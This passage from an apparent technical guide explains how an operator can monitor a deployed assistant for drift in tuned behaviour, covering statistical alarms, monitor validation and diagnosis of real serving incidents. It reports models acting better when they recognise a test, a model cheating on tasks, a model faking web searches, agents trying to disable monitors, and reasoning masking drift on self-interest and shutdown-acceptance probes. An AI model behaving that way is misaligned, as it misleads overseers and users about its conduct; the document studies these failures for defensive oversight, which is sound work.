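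These gains are modest, and the default settings allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm. The questions also had answer keys, whereas the bank's reviewers will sometimes disagree about what counts as brief. A judge can even delay an alarm, as Zhang and colleagues explain in an appendix, because adding its grades widens the range of values that an estimate can take, which loosens the bounds. With a weight of one, the range triples from [0, 1] to [−1, 2]. The judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the estimate's variance enough to make up for the looser bounds.

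### What the guarantee costs

The GLIDE library's tutorial *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates 50 weeks of monitoring a customer assistant for hallucinations. Each week a judge grades 100 conversations and people grade 20 of them. The alarm threshold is a hallucination rate of 30 percent.

In the first simulation, the true rate stays at 28 percent. Ordinary weekly intervals raise false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the anytime-valid monitor raises none. The small samples may have contributed, since 20 labels a week is well below the 50 that Martinon and colleagues recommend for ordinary intervals. After 50 weeks and 1,000 human labels, the monitor's estimate is 29.9 percent, but its lower bound is only 24.8 percent.

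In the second simulation, the true rate stays at 28 percent through week 15, then climbs steadily to 63 percent over the next 30 weeks. The weekly intervals raise their first alarm in week 10, before the rise begins. The anytime-valid monitor raises its alarm in week 38, when the true rate is about 55 percent, nearly twice the original.

The tutorial ran the monitor at only 70 percent confidence, which allows a 30 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole period. A bank that wanted 95 percent confidence would have to wait longer or grade more. The tutorial simulated only one stream for each case, so week 38 is an example and doesn't establish a typical delay.

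Some of the delay arises because the method is conservative. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* reports that the anytime-valid monitors' false-alarm rate stayed close to zero in 250 simulated streams without drift, although the settings allowed 20 percent. Newer bounds may remove part of this delay. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) derives one that was tighter in its tests than other bounds of its type for averages that change over time. GLIDE's *Monitors* documentation describes a faster version based on a normal approximation, which needs tens of human labels in every batch for its guarantee to hold.

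### Why a running average reacts slowly

The rest of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period. In the second simulation, the weekly rate passed 30 percent in week 18, but the true average since week 1 didn't pass it until week 25, because it included 15 good weeks. The monitor then needed another 13 weeks of evidence.

This gets worse with age. Suppose the bank's assistant has a 10 percent failure rate for m weeks, which then jumps to 20 percent, and the threshold is 12 percent. The running average reaches the threshold after k bad weeks, where

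k = m × (12 − 10)/(20 − 12) = m/4

After one good year, the bank would have to wait 13 weeks for the average even to reach the threshold, and after two good years it would have to wait 26 weeks.

GLIDE's *Monitors* guide suggests averaging only over recent batches. An eight-week window soon drops the good year's results, but it contains less evidence. If people grade 100 replies a week and the release rate is known precisely, a single test on eight weeks of data can reliably detect a fall of about 3 points from 90 percent adherence. A test on a full year of data can detect a lasting fall of about 1.2 points. The bank also can't apply an ordinary test to a moving window every week, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely.

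Change-detection methods deal with this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test, or their combined evidence, passes a threshold. A test that started last week is not slowed by a year of good results before it. In exchange, these methods give up the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) instead limits how often false alarms occur, measured by the average time until the first one. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that if this average is finite, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually.

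The bank can still make a false alarm unlikely within a given period. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that a detector with threshold A runs for an average of at least A checks before a false alarm, and that the chance of a false alarm within the first m checks is at most m/A. If the bank checks weekly and sets A to 1,040, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent in the first year and at most 10 percent over the first two years.

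The bank could run both kinds of monitor, one for sudden changes and one for small, lasting losses, and divide its allowance for false alarms between them. It should also start a new test whenever it makes a known change, such as editing the system prompt, while keeping the release-day standard.

### Watching several preferences at once

If the bank tracks each of its four preferences in five slices, it runs 20 tests. At the 5 percent level, a single round of 20 independent tests has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent equally among the tests, so each test uses a 0.25 percent level.

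For a fixed comparison, this raises the sample needed to detect a 5-point fall from about 560 to nearly 1,100 answers per window. In the betting version, the gambler has to reach £400 instead of £20. Because the money grows by multiplication, this takes only about twice as many replies, 180 instead of 90 in the earlier example. But each slice needs that many replies of its own, so the bank should track only combinations it would act on.

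Pooling the slices to avoid the correction can hide the failure completely. Li tested this with real graded replies, arranged so that quality fell on one criterion in one topic. A cheap judge graded every reply, and a stronger one graded a sample. When Li pooled the topics, the monitor never detected a mild fall, even with the strong judge grading 30 percent of the replies. Separate monitors for each topic and criterion, with a Bonferroni correction, could detect it with the same amount of grading, although at the 30 percent rate they missed it in 28 percent of runs.

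Li also tried increasing the strong judge's share automatically as evidence of a problem grew. This cost 21 to 28 percent as much as grading everything with the strong judge, but detection took longer. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the sampling rate depends only on past evidence.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. If the bank can tolerate a few, it can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged slices that haven't changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a method that lowers the threshold for an alarm when several slices show evidence of change at once, which suits a system prompt edit that affects many topics. The slices don't have to be independent. In their simulations with fixed change times, the method found more of the real changes than an adjusted version of a classical method, and found them sooner. But because it also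 checks repeatedly for recent changes, its limit on errors rises the longer the bank monitors.

### Setting the tolerated loss first

The bank should write down the largest drop in score it will tolerate before it sees any monitoring data. Otherwise, a team that sees a 4-point drop may decide that 5 points was always acceptable, or a team that wants to replace the assistant may settle on 3. The limit should depend on how many customers a drop would affect and how badly, not on how much the scores usually vary.

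The loss the bank tolerates is smaller than the loss its monitor can reliably detect. If the bank tolerates 2 points and tests whether the loss exceeds that, a true loss of 2.5 points will rarely raise an alarm. The bank also has to choose a larger loss that it wants to catch 80 percent of the time, and the gap between that loss and the tolerated one determines the sample size. The table gives invented examples for single comparisons. They account for the different adherence rates in the two windows but not for repeated or multiple tests.

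| Preference or slice | Adherence at release | Tolerated loss | Loss to catch | Graded answers per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting false premises | 90% | 2 points | 7 points | 720 |
| Refusing personal investment advice | 98% | 1 point | 3 points | 1,320 |
| Brevity | 85% | 5 points | 15 points | 260 |
| All preferences, fraud messages | 90% | 2 points | 12 points | 210 |

The limit for investment advice has to be tight because failures start out rare. If the bank tolerated a 5-point loss, wrongful recommendations could rise from 2 to 7 percent of advice requests without an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also give a version of their test for relative increases, so the bank could instead set the limit at, say, a 50 percent rise in failures. Either way, if the bank receives fewer than 1,320 advice requests in a month, it would have to use a longer window, rely more on probes, or accept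 that it can detect only a larger loss.

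## Validating the monitor before relying on it

By the formulas, 720 graded answers per window give the bank an 80 percent chance of catching a 7-point loss in how often its assistant corrects false premises. A real monitor can do worse. The judge may miss subtle failures, or a bug may send half of the probes to an old version of the assistant. To find out, the bank has to run the monitor on changes whose true size it knows. It should take these steps in order:

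1. Null test: compare two samples from the unchanged assistant. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise or a fault.
2. Known doses: make copies of the assistant worse by known amounts, and check that the monitor's readings fall accordingly.
3. Repeat scoring: have the judge grade the same replies twice, to learn how much of the noise comes from the judge.
4. Minimum detectable drift: use the measured noise to calculate the smallest change the monitor would detect 80 percent of the time.
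5. Equivalence bound: when the monitor finds nothing, calculate how large a drift could still be hidden.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a preprint that Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University released in October 2026, works through all five steps on real models.

Kaplan tested two open models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before answering, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. He used 30 questions for each of two stable tendencies, which he calls dispositions. The first set tests self-interest, or whether the model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require. The second tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. Each question has six paraphrases, which gives 180 probes per disposition. A third set contains 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without paraphrases. A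 larger Llama model classified the replies as aligned or not.

He chose the two dispositions because they had moved most in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions for them. This was sensible, since the largest effects in a small run are partly luck. Self-interest had worsened by about 18 points in that run and by 12 on the new questions.

### Comparing an unchanged system with itself

Kaplan had every version of the models answer every probe twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences largely cancelled out, averaging 0.6 points over 40 comparisons. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40, as expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 comparisons for accepting oversight and in none for harmful requests.

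Forty comparisons give only a rough check of the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 10 percent instead of 5, there would still be a 22 percent chance of seeing two or fewer false alarms. The bank can run more comparisons without collecting new replies for each one by repeatedly drawing two samples from a single large pool. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* repeated the draw 1,000 times for each model it studied.

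A null test also measures only the noise from sources that vary between its two samples. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different server instances, the readings varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift his probes could detect. An API customer can't choose the server, so the bank should take its null samples on different days and at different hours.

Comparing an unchanged system with itself can also expose bugs. Kaplan adapted the method from his September paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which compared ordinary replies with those from speculative decoding. With a strict acceptance rule, speculative decoding should produce the same distribution of replies as the ordinary model, apart from tiny rounding differences. If two ordinary samples agree but the speculative one differs, the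 fault is in the software that produced it. During development, this check caught two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

The bank's equivalent is an empty release, in which the bank redeploys the same assistant under a new version number and the monitor processes it as an update. If the new version appears worse, the deployment or monitoring software is probably at fault.

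The bank can check its statistics even earlier, on simulated grades. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main statistics before running any models, once with no effect and once with an effect of known size. The paper replaced one simple comparison after finding that it would have given a misleading positive result.

### Inducing drift of known strength

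A monitor that gives every reply full marks would pass any null test, so we also have to check that the bank responds to a real loss. Kaplan created losses by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same, so any differences between the versions came from the harmful answers or from chance.

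He compared each version with one trained on correct answers only. Even training on correct medical advice made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. If he had compared them only with the original models, he would have attributed that drop to the harmful answers too. After fine-tuning, the bank needs to compare its model with the release version to measure how much customers have lost, and with a matched version trained on harmless data to help explain why.

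With reasoning on, Qwen trained entirely on harmful answers gave the aligned response to self-interest probes 12 points less often than Qwen trained on correct answers (95 percent interval, 8 to 17 points). Training on risky rather than prudent financial advice lowered the self-interest measure by 41 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen. The 6-point drop was marginal, and no longer clear once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

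Known doses are better for checking the direction and order of a monitor's readings than their exact size. In the September paper, Kaplan used earlier measurements to predict the losses from two damaged versions. The monitor ranked the versions correctly, but both losses were about twice as large as predicted because he had changed the sampling method and added harder problems. The bank should therefore have people grade a sample of each dose's outputs on the same prompts it will use in the test.

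Tests on changed models need to include changes of different sizes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduced TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of a model, made by methods such as fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps or removing increasing shares of its weights. Tracking log-probabilities reliably detected even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues later tested their border-input method on the same kind of graded changes. These tests show how small a change a detector can detect, but not whether a preference monitor would recognise a harmful one.

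### Why more questions helped more than a better judge

When Kaplan had the classifier score 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time. He could then divide the variance in each comparison by source. The classifier accounted for 2 to 16 percent, the models' own randomness for 73 to 96 percent, and real differences that varied from question to question for the rest.

Even in the comparison where it mattered most, replacing the classifier with a perfectly consistent one would have removed only 16 percent of the variance and reduced the standard error by about 8 percent. Using 36 questions instead of 30 would have reduced it by about as much, and doubling the number of questions would have reduced it by 29 percent.

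New questions add more information than new paraphrases because a model tends to answer all the paraphrases of a question alike. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance by up to three, so the 360 replies from one version, two per probe, could carry as little information as 120 independent replies.

Repeat scoring measures only a judge's inconsistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time would get a perfect result. Kaplan used the same classifier to label medical advice, and on answers of known quality it recognised all the correct ones but only 77 percent of the harmful ones. With reasoning off, it labelled 54 percent of the fully harmful Qwen's answers as harmful. If it missed the same share of harmful answers there, the true figure would be about 70 percent. A better judge would have measured the size of the change more accurately, though it would barely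 have narrowed the margin of error.

### The smallest detectable drift, and what could still be hidden

With the 30 questions on self-interest, the minimum detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, which varied little because it gave the aligned answer about 95 percent of the time. For Qwen with reasoning off and Llama, which were less consistent, the minimum was about 6.5 to 11 points. Kaplan would have needed 50 to 140 questions to detect a 5-point drift in those models.

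With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest drift the monitor could detect was 11 to 23 points. Detecting a drift of 5 points would take roughly 170 to 760 requests, because precision improves with the square root of the number of requests. If the bank tested its investment rule with 35 questions, the assistant could easily get 10 points worse without triggering an alarm.

When a monitor finds no significant change, the bank still needs to know how large a change the monitor could have missed. An equivalence bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90 percent confidence interval. The interval is 90 percent because a large loss and a large gain must both be ruled out, each with its own test at the 5 percent level.

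Suppose the bank measures a 1-point fall in how often the assistant corrects false premises, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The 90 percent interval runs from a 3.5-point fall to a 1.5-point rise. The fall isn't statistically significant, but the interval includes losses greater than the 2 points the bank tolerates, so the bank can't yet say that the assistant is within that limit. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that an unchanged assistant is within the limit, the bank would need a standard error of about 0.8 points, which requires three and a half times as many probes.

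In Kaplan's study, Llama trained on correct advice scored 2.2 points lower on self-interest than the original, a difference that was not significant. The bound was 8.6 points, so the result is weak evidence that correct advice did no harm. The bank should also choose its bound in advance. Kaplan did so in the September paper but calculated the drift study's bounds after the experiments.

### Reasoning can hide the drift

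Kaplan's main result came from testing the same fine-tuned Qwen models with reasoning on and off. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest, relative to the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
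| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

After training on data in which 75 percent of the answers were harmful, the model passed with reasoning on but was 30.4 points worse with reasoning off, using the same weights. Measurements of its internal activations tracked the reasoning-off results, which suggests that training had changed the model and that reasoning kept most of that change from showing in its answers.

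A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment on the 75 percent version, the loss was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with reasoning limited to 256 tokens, which was usually too few for the model to finish. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, but less. The reasoning rarely favoured a misaligned action before an aligned answer, so the model didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that training on direct answers mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning allows its original safety training to take effect, but his experiments don't show which explanation is right.

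The drift may also have been less completely hidden than the table suggests. For the 75 percent version with reasoning on, the equivalence bound was 2.9 points, but this didn't include variation between server instances. When Kaplan compared versions on the same server with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, he detected a loss of 4.4 points. In this comparison he also cut long reasoning short and made the model answer, whereas earlier he had discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. Drift may have been greater in the replies with the longest reasoning.

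The bank therefore has to validate and monitor every setting its customers encounter. If the assistant reasons about complaints but answers balance questions directly, the bank should run the probes in both modes. It should run them again if it lowers the limit on reasoning tokens, and count how often the model runs out of tokens before replying. In Kaplan's first experiment, even the version trained on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30 percent of the probes, whereas the original model almost never did.

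The 30.4 points are evidence that a setting can hide a large change, but the bank can't use them to estimate how much change reasoning would hide in a large commercial model. Kaplan, the study's only author, tested two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. He fine-tuned them deliberately and did only one training run for most doses. The checks on the classifier were also limited. An AI assistant labelled 60 replies, and Kaplan labelled only 20 of them himself. Nobody has yet shown that reasoning hides the kind of drift an ordinary provider update might cause.

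### Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

Kaplan's probes also looked like tests. Two judges rated how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average was 6 out of 7. Answers to the questions that looked more like tests drifted about as much as answers to the others, so he found no sign that the resemblance affected his results, but he couldn't rule it out. A monitor built on recognisable probes would miss drift in a model that deliberately behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

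Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in a safety test than in similar real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gap as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and reports that the models' beliefs about the test's purpose mattered most. The models succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

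These figures are correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the right or wrong purpose of the evaluation shifted its success substantially in opposite directions. The tests matched real situations only approximately. Still, a false-premise probe could fail in the same way if the bank's assistant mistook it for a test of politeness and agreed with the customer.

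Other models do react to a plain announcement. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), one sentence announcing an alignment test changed the answers of models from 13 developer families. Forum user peralice (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when told in one line that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls these results very tentative.

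There is also evidence that recognising a test often changes a model's behaviour little. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and, according to Kaplan's summary, found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The paper argues that a safety claim should specify which kind of awareness it measures.

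An update may change the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, so the difference may not cancel in a before-and-after comparison as a constant one would. Suppose the bank's assistant follows a guideline 95 percent of the time when it recognises a probe and 85 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 40 percent of probes, the measured rate is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 85 = 89 percent. If an update raises recognition to 80 percent, the measured rate rises to 93 percent, while customers get the same service as before. Compliance with the guideline in real use could even fall by 4 points without lowering the probe score. Recognition does change between versions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

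Rewording the probes is a limited way to keep models from recognising them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that editing prompts becomes less effective as models grow, because larger models rely less on a test's format to recognise it. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), a new generation of models may also recognise a test that seemed realistic to the previous generation.

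### Checking the probes against live traffic

The bank can take its probes from real messages, after removing personal details. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's researchers took the opening of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as tests or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The replayed conversations were much closer to real ones, and their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations on all three of the researchers' measures of awareness.

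Replay needs its own null test, in which a model replays its own conversations and the results should match its behaviour in real use. When the researchers ran this test on GPT-5.4, some behaviours didn't match because the replay software didn't fully reproduce the live environment. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, and they attribute most of that error to the replay environment. Without such mismatches, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

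The bank's assistant may also look up accounts, which makes replay harder because the balances will have changed. In a separate test on coding conversations, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated conversation for the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs at first, and in 49.5 percent once the simulating model had the original conversation, the matching code and records of earlier tool calls. The bank could similarly store each lookup with the conversation and return the same result during replay.

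The bank should also compare the assistant's adherence rate on probes with its rate on similar live messages. It can do this each month by grading live messages that contain a false premise. If the gap was 2 points at release and is now 9, the probe score no longer represents what customers get. The gap may have grown because the assistant recognises the probes, or because live messages have become harder, so the bank should match the two sets by topic and difficulty.

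Live traffic is only a partial answer because it contains few rare cases and nobody controls how it changes. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A model might also distinguish real messages from replayed ones by some clue that the bank's builders missed.

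### Validating in production

The last checks use the live pipeline, and the bank can begin by replaying past incidents. If an edit to the system prompt once made the assistant stop correcting customers, the bank can restore that prompt in a test copy and see whether the monitor raises an alarm, and after how many graded replies. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an obvious case to copy, but OpenAI withdrew that version, so the bank would have to imitate it with a system prompt that tells the assistant to flatter customers. A replay is also too easy a test if the team designed the monitor's measures after that incident, so the bank should hold back a few incidents from the people who write the probes.

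Williams and colleagues provide a published example, but it is limited to a single, relatively common behaviour. Their retrospective automated audit of a simulated deployment would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI has also tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. Neither case concerns the gradual loss of a tuned preference, and there seems to be no published replay test that does.

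Next, the bank can seed known changes in shadow traffic, which means copies of live messages that go to a second assistant whose replies no customer sees. An altered system prompt gives a customer without the weights a way to control the dose. In an invented example, human graders find that the normal assistant corrects 90 percent of false premises, and that a copy with the line "never contradict the customer" corrects 40 percent. The bank then sends a random share of the shadow messages to the altered copy:

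| Share sent to the altered copy | True loss | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | Raise almost no alarms |
| 4% | 2 points, the tolerated loss | Rarely raise an alarm |
| 14% | 7 points, the loss to catch | Raise an alarm about 80% of the time |

With fifty trials at the 7-point dose, the bank could estimate the alarm rate to within about 11 percentage points. For a more precise estimate, it can grade a large pool of replies from each copy once and draw thousands of simulated windows from the pools. It should still run a few trials through the live pipeline, without warning the staff who respond to alarms, because simulation can't reveal a broken data feed or an alert that nobody reads.

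Changing the system prompt is a realistic way to test the monitor. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X received a modified system prompt. Naveed and Fain's agreeable prompts also changed behaviour dramatically. But a prompt doesn't always have the intended effect. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each probe, as if Qwen had written them, and Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score with correct examples. Without human grades, it was impossible to tell whether the harmful examples had failed to change Qwen's behaviour or the monitor had failed to detect the change.

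Mixing in replies from an altered copy also imitates only one kind of drift, where some replies fail outright and the rest don't change. An update to the weights might make every reply slightly worse, or damage only one language. To cover more cases, the bank can alter the prompt for a single slice, or fine-tune a small open model by several different amounts and run its probes and judge on each version.

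No published study seems to seed preference drift in shadow traffic and count how often a monitor catches it. The closest work injects other faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) simulates production failures in language-model agents, and *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) adds faults such as delays to calls between agents. The dosing scheme above is therefore a proposal that the bank has to test for itself. The bank should also repeat the null test and at least one seeded loss whenever it replaces the judge, rewrites the rubric or changes the sampling code, because the earlier results apply to a monitor it no longer uses.

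## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding

An alarm shows that a score has fallen, but not whether the cause is a change in the inputs, the served system, the people who rate the replies or the judge. Each cause requires a different fix. For example, if the score fell because the judge had become stricter, retraining the bank's assistant would change a model that was working.

### Four readings

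The bank can tell these causes apart with four readings:

- **Input tests** compare the topics and wording of recent messages with the reference window.
- **The probe set** has the assistant answer the fixed prompts again, and the judge grade the replies.
- **Re-rated stored answers** are release-day replies that reviewers rate again without knowing which ones are old.
- **The human-labelled sample** consists of recent live replies that both people and the judge grade, so that the bank can count how often they disagree.

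| Cause | Input tests | Probe set | Re-rated stored answers | Human-labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Shift | Steady | Steady | Usual agreement |
| Changed served system | Steady | Score changes | Steady | Usual agreement |
| Changed human standards | Steady | Steady | Ratings change | More disagreement |
| Changed judge | Steady | Score changes | Steady | More disagreement |

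Because the judge grades the probes, a change in either the judge or the system alters the probe score. The human-labelled sample helps identify which one changed. Disagreement between people and the judge can come from a change in either, and the stored answers show whether people's judgments have changed.

The table is based on what each reading holds fixed, not on a trial with real incidents, and real alarms will be less clear-cut. Two causes can occur together. An unchanged judge can also be less reliable on a new kind of message. The inputs then shift and disagreement rises, but the judge still gives the stored replies their old grades.

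A steady reading is informative only if the sample was large enough to detect the change. If all four readings are precise and steady but live adherence has fallen, the alarm may be false, or the probes and input tests may not cover the kind of message that is failing. Staff should then read some of the failures and turn them into new probes.

### An alarm about false premises

In a hypothetical example, the bank's assistant corrected 90 percent of false premises at release but now corrects 80 percent in live traffic, according to the judge's grades. The bank has just changed its overdraft fees, and customers are confused about them.

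| False-premise messages | Share and adherence at release | Share and adherence now |
|---|---|---|
| About overdrafts | 40% / 84% | 60% / 74% |
| About anything else | 60% / 94% | 40% / 89% |
| All | 90% | 80% |

The inputs have shifted. With the mix of inputs seen at release, adherence would now be 0.4 × 74 + 0.6 × 89 = 83 percent, so the harder mix explains three points of the ten-point drop.

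On 400 false-premise probes, adherence has fallen from 91 to 84 percent. Forty probes went from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass. The standard error is about 1.8 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers accept 88 percent of 300 stored replies, down from 89 percent at release. People and the judge agree on 92 percent of recent replies, down from 93 percent before. The reviewers and the judge therefore seem sound, and most of the fall comes from the served system.

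The bank's records show three changes in the past month: a new instruction in the system prompt to keep replies under 60 words, a rebuilt index for document retrieval, and a new safety filter from the provider. Anthropic has twice had to find faults among overlapping changes like these.

### Three serving bugs in 2025

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributes the worsening of some of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 to its serving infrastructure alone. The postmortem concerns general quality and doesn't examine whether Claude still followed its tuned preferences.

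On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. If a wrong server answered a user, it was likely to receive that user's follow-up messages too. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server during this period, while others noticed nothing.

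On 25 August, a misconfiguration on one type of chip began making nonsensical tokens likely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each token and removed a workaround from December 2024, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. The same prompt might work once and fail the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

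Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

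Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other two changes during September. It couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too, as a precaution. It also switched to a more exact but slightly less efficient method of selecting tokens.

An overall average would hide a small routing error, just as it would hide a failure on fraud messages. If misrouted replies satisfied a preference 70 percent of the time instead of 90, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would lower adherence by only 0.16 percentage points. If the operator records which group of servers produced each reply, it can detect the 20-point gap with about 60 replies from each group. API customers usually can't see this information, so the provider has to check.

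### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another series of complaints to changes in the software around the model. The weights were not the cause, and the API was unaffected. This post is also about general quality, especially in coding.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the screen appear frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
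- On 26 March, it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software should have done this once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.
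- On 16 April, it added length limits to the system prompt: 25 words between tool calls, and 100 words for final answers unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic found the effect of the length limits by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limits on 20 April.

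A 3 percent drop on one evaluation could be chance when a team tests many lines, and the post gives no margin of error. The drop appeared on two models, which makes chance less likely. The method also misses cases where either of two instructions is enough to cause the harm, because removing only one of them makes no difference.

### Tracing a change in the served system

Both episodes show why an operator needs a change log that covers even routine changes. For each change, the bank should record when it started, which customers it reached and how to undo it. The log should include changes to the judge, the rubric and the monitoring code, so that staff can compare adherence scores and complaints with every change that might explain them.

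A staged rollout makes the cause easier to identify. The bank gives a new version to a random 5 percent of customers and compares them with the rest over the same weeks. Both groups face the same fees, news, reviewers and judge, so the new version is the likely cause of any difference between them. With 100,000 conversations a month, two weeks at 5 percent would yield about 25 fraud messages, enough to detect a drop in adherence from 90 to 50 percent but few smaller changes.

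Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups before the 2025 bugs, so staged releases help only if the measures are sensitive enough to detect problems. The limited release also has to last long enough to include unusual situations, such as a session left idle for an hour. After the 2026 episode, Anthropic promised "soak periods" of limited use before a wider release for any change that might reduce intelligence.

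Tests also have to run on the production system. A test server wouldn't have shown a routing error that depended on live load balancing. Anthropic promised in 2025 to run quality evaluations continuously in production, and in 2026 to have more of its staff use the same build of Claude Code as the public.

User reports helped Anthropic in both cases, particularly when they included examples that engineers could reproduce. They are likely to be less useful for detecting drift from tuned preferences, because a customer will probably complain about a Thai word in an English reply but may leave satisfied when the assistant accepts their false belief.

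To finish its diagnosis, the bank reruns the 400 probes, undoing one change at a time. With the old retrieval index, the assistant scores 84.5 percent, hardly better than before. Without the 60-word line, it scores 90.5 percent. Adding only that line to the release-day setup lowers the score from 91 to 85 percent. The line is therefore the main cause, even though the bank can't test the provider's filter by switching it off.

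Detecting smaller effects takes more probes, and so does testing many lines at once. If 8 percent of probes change grade between two versions, detecting a 3-point effect for each of 20 lines takes about 1,300 probes per line with a Bonferroni correction.

### Privacy limits on reading conversations

Reading the conversations in which a failure happened is often the quickest way to understand it, but those conversations may contain private information. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. In 2025, these limits protected users but also kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

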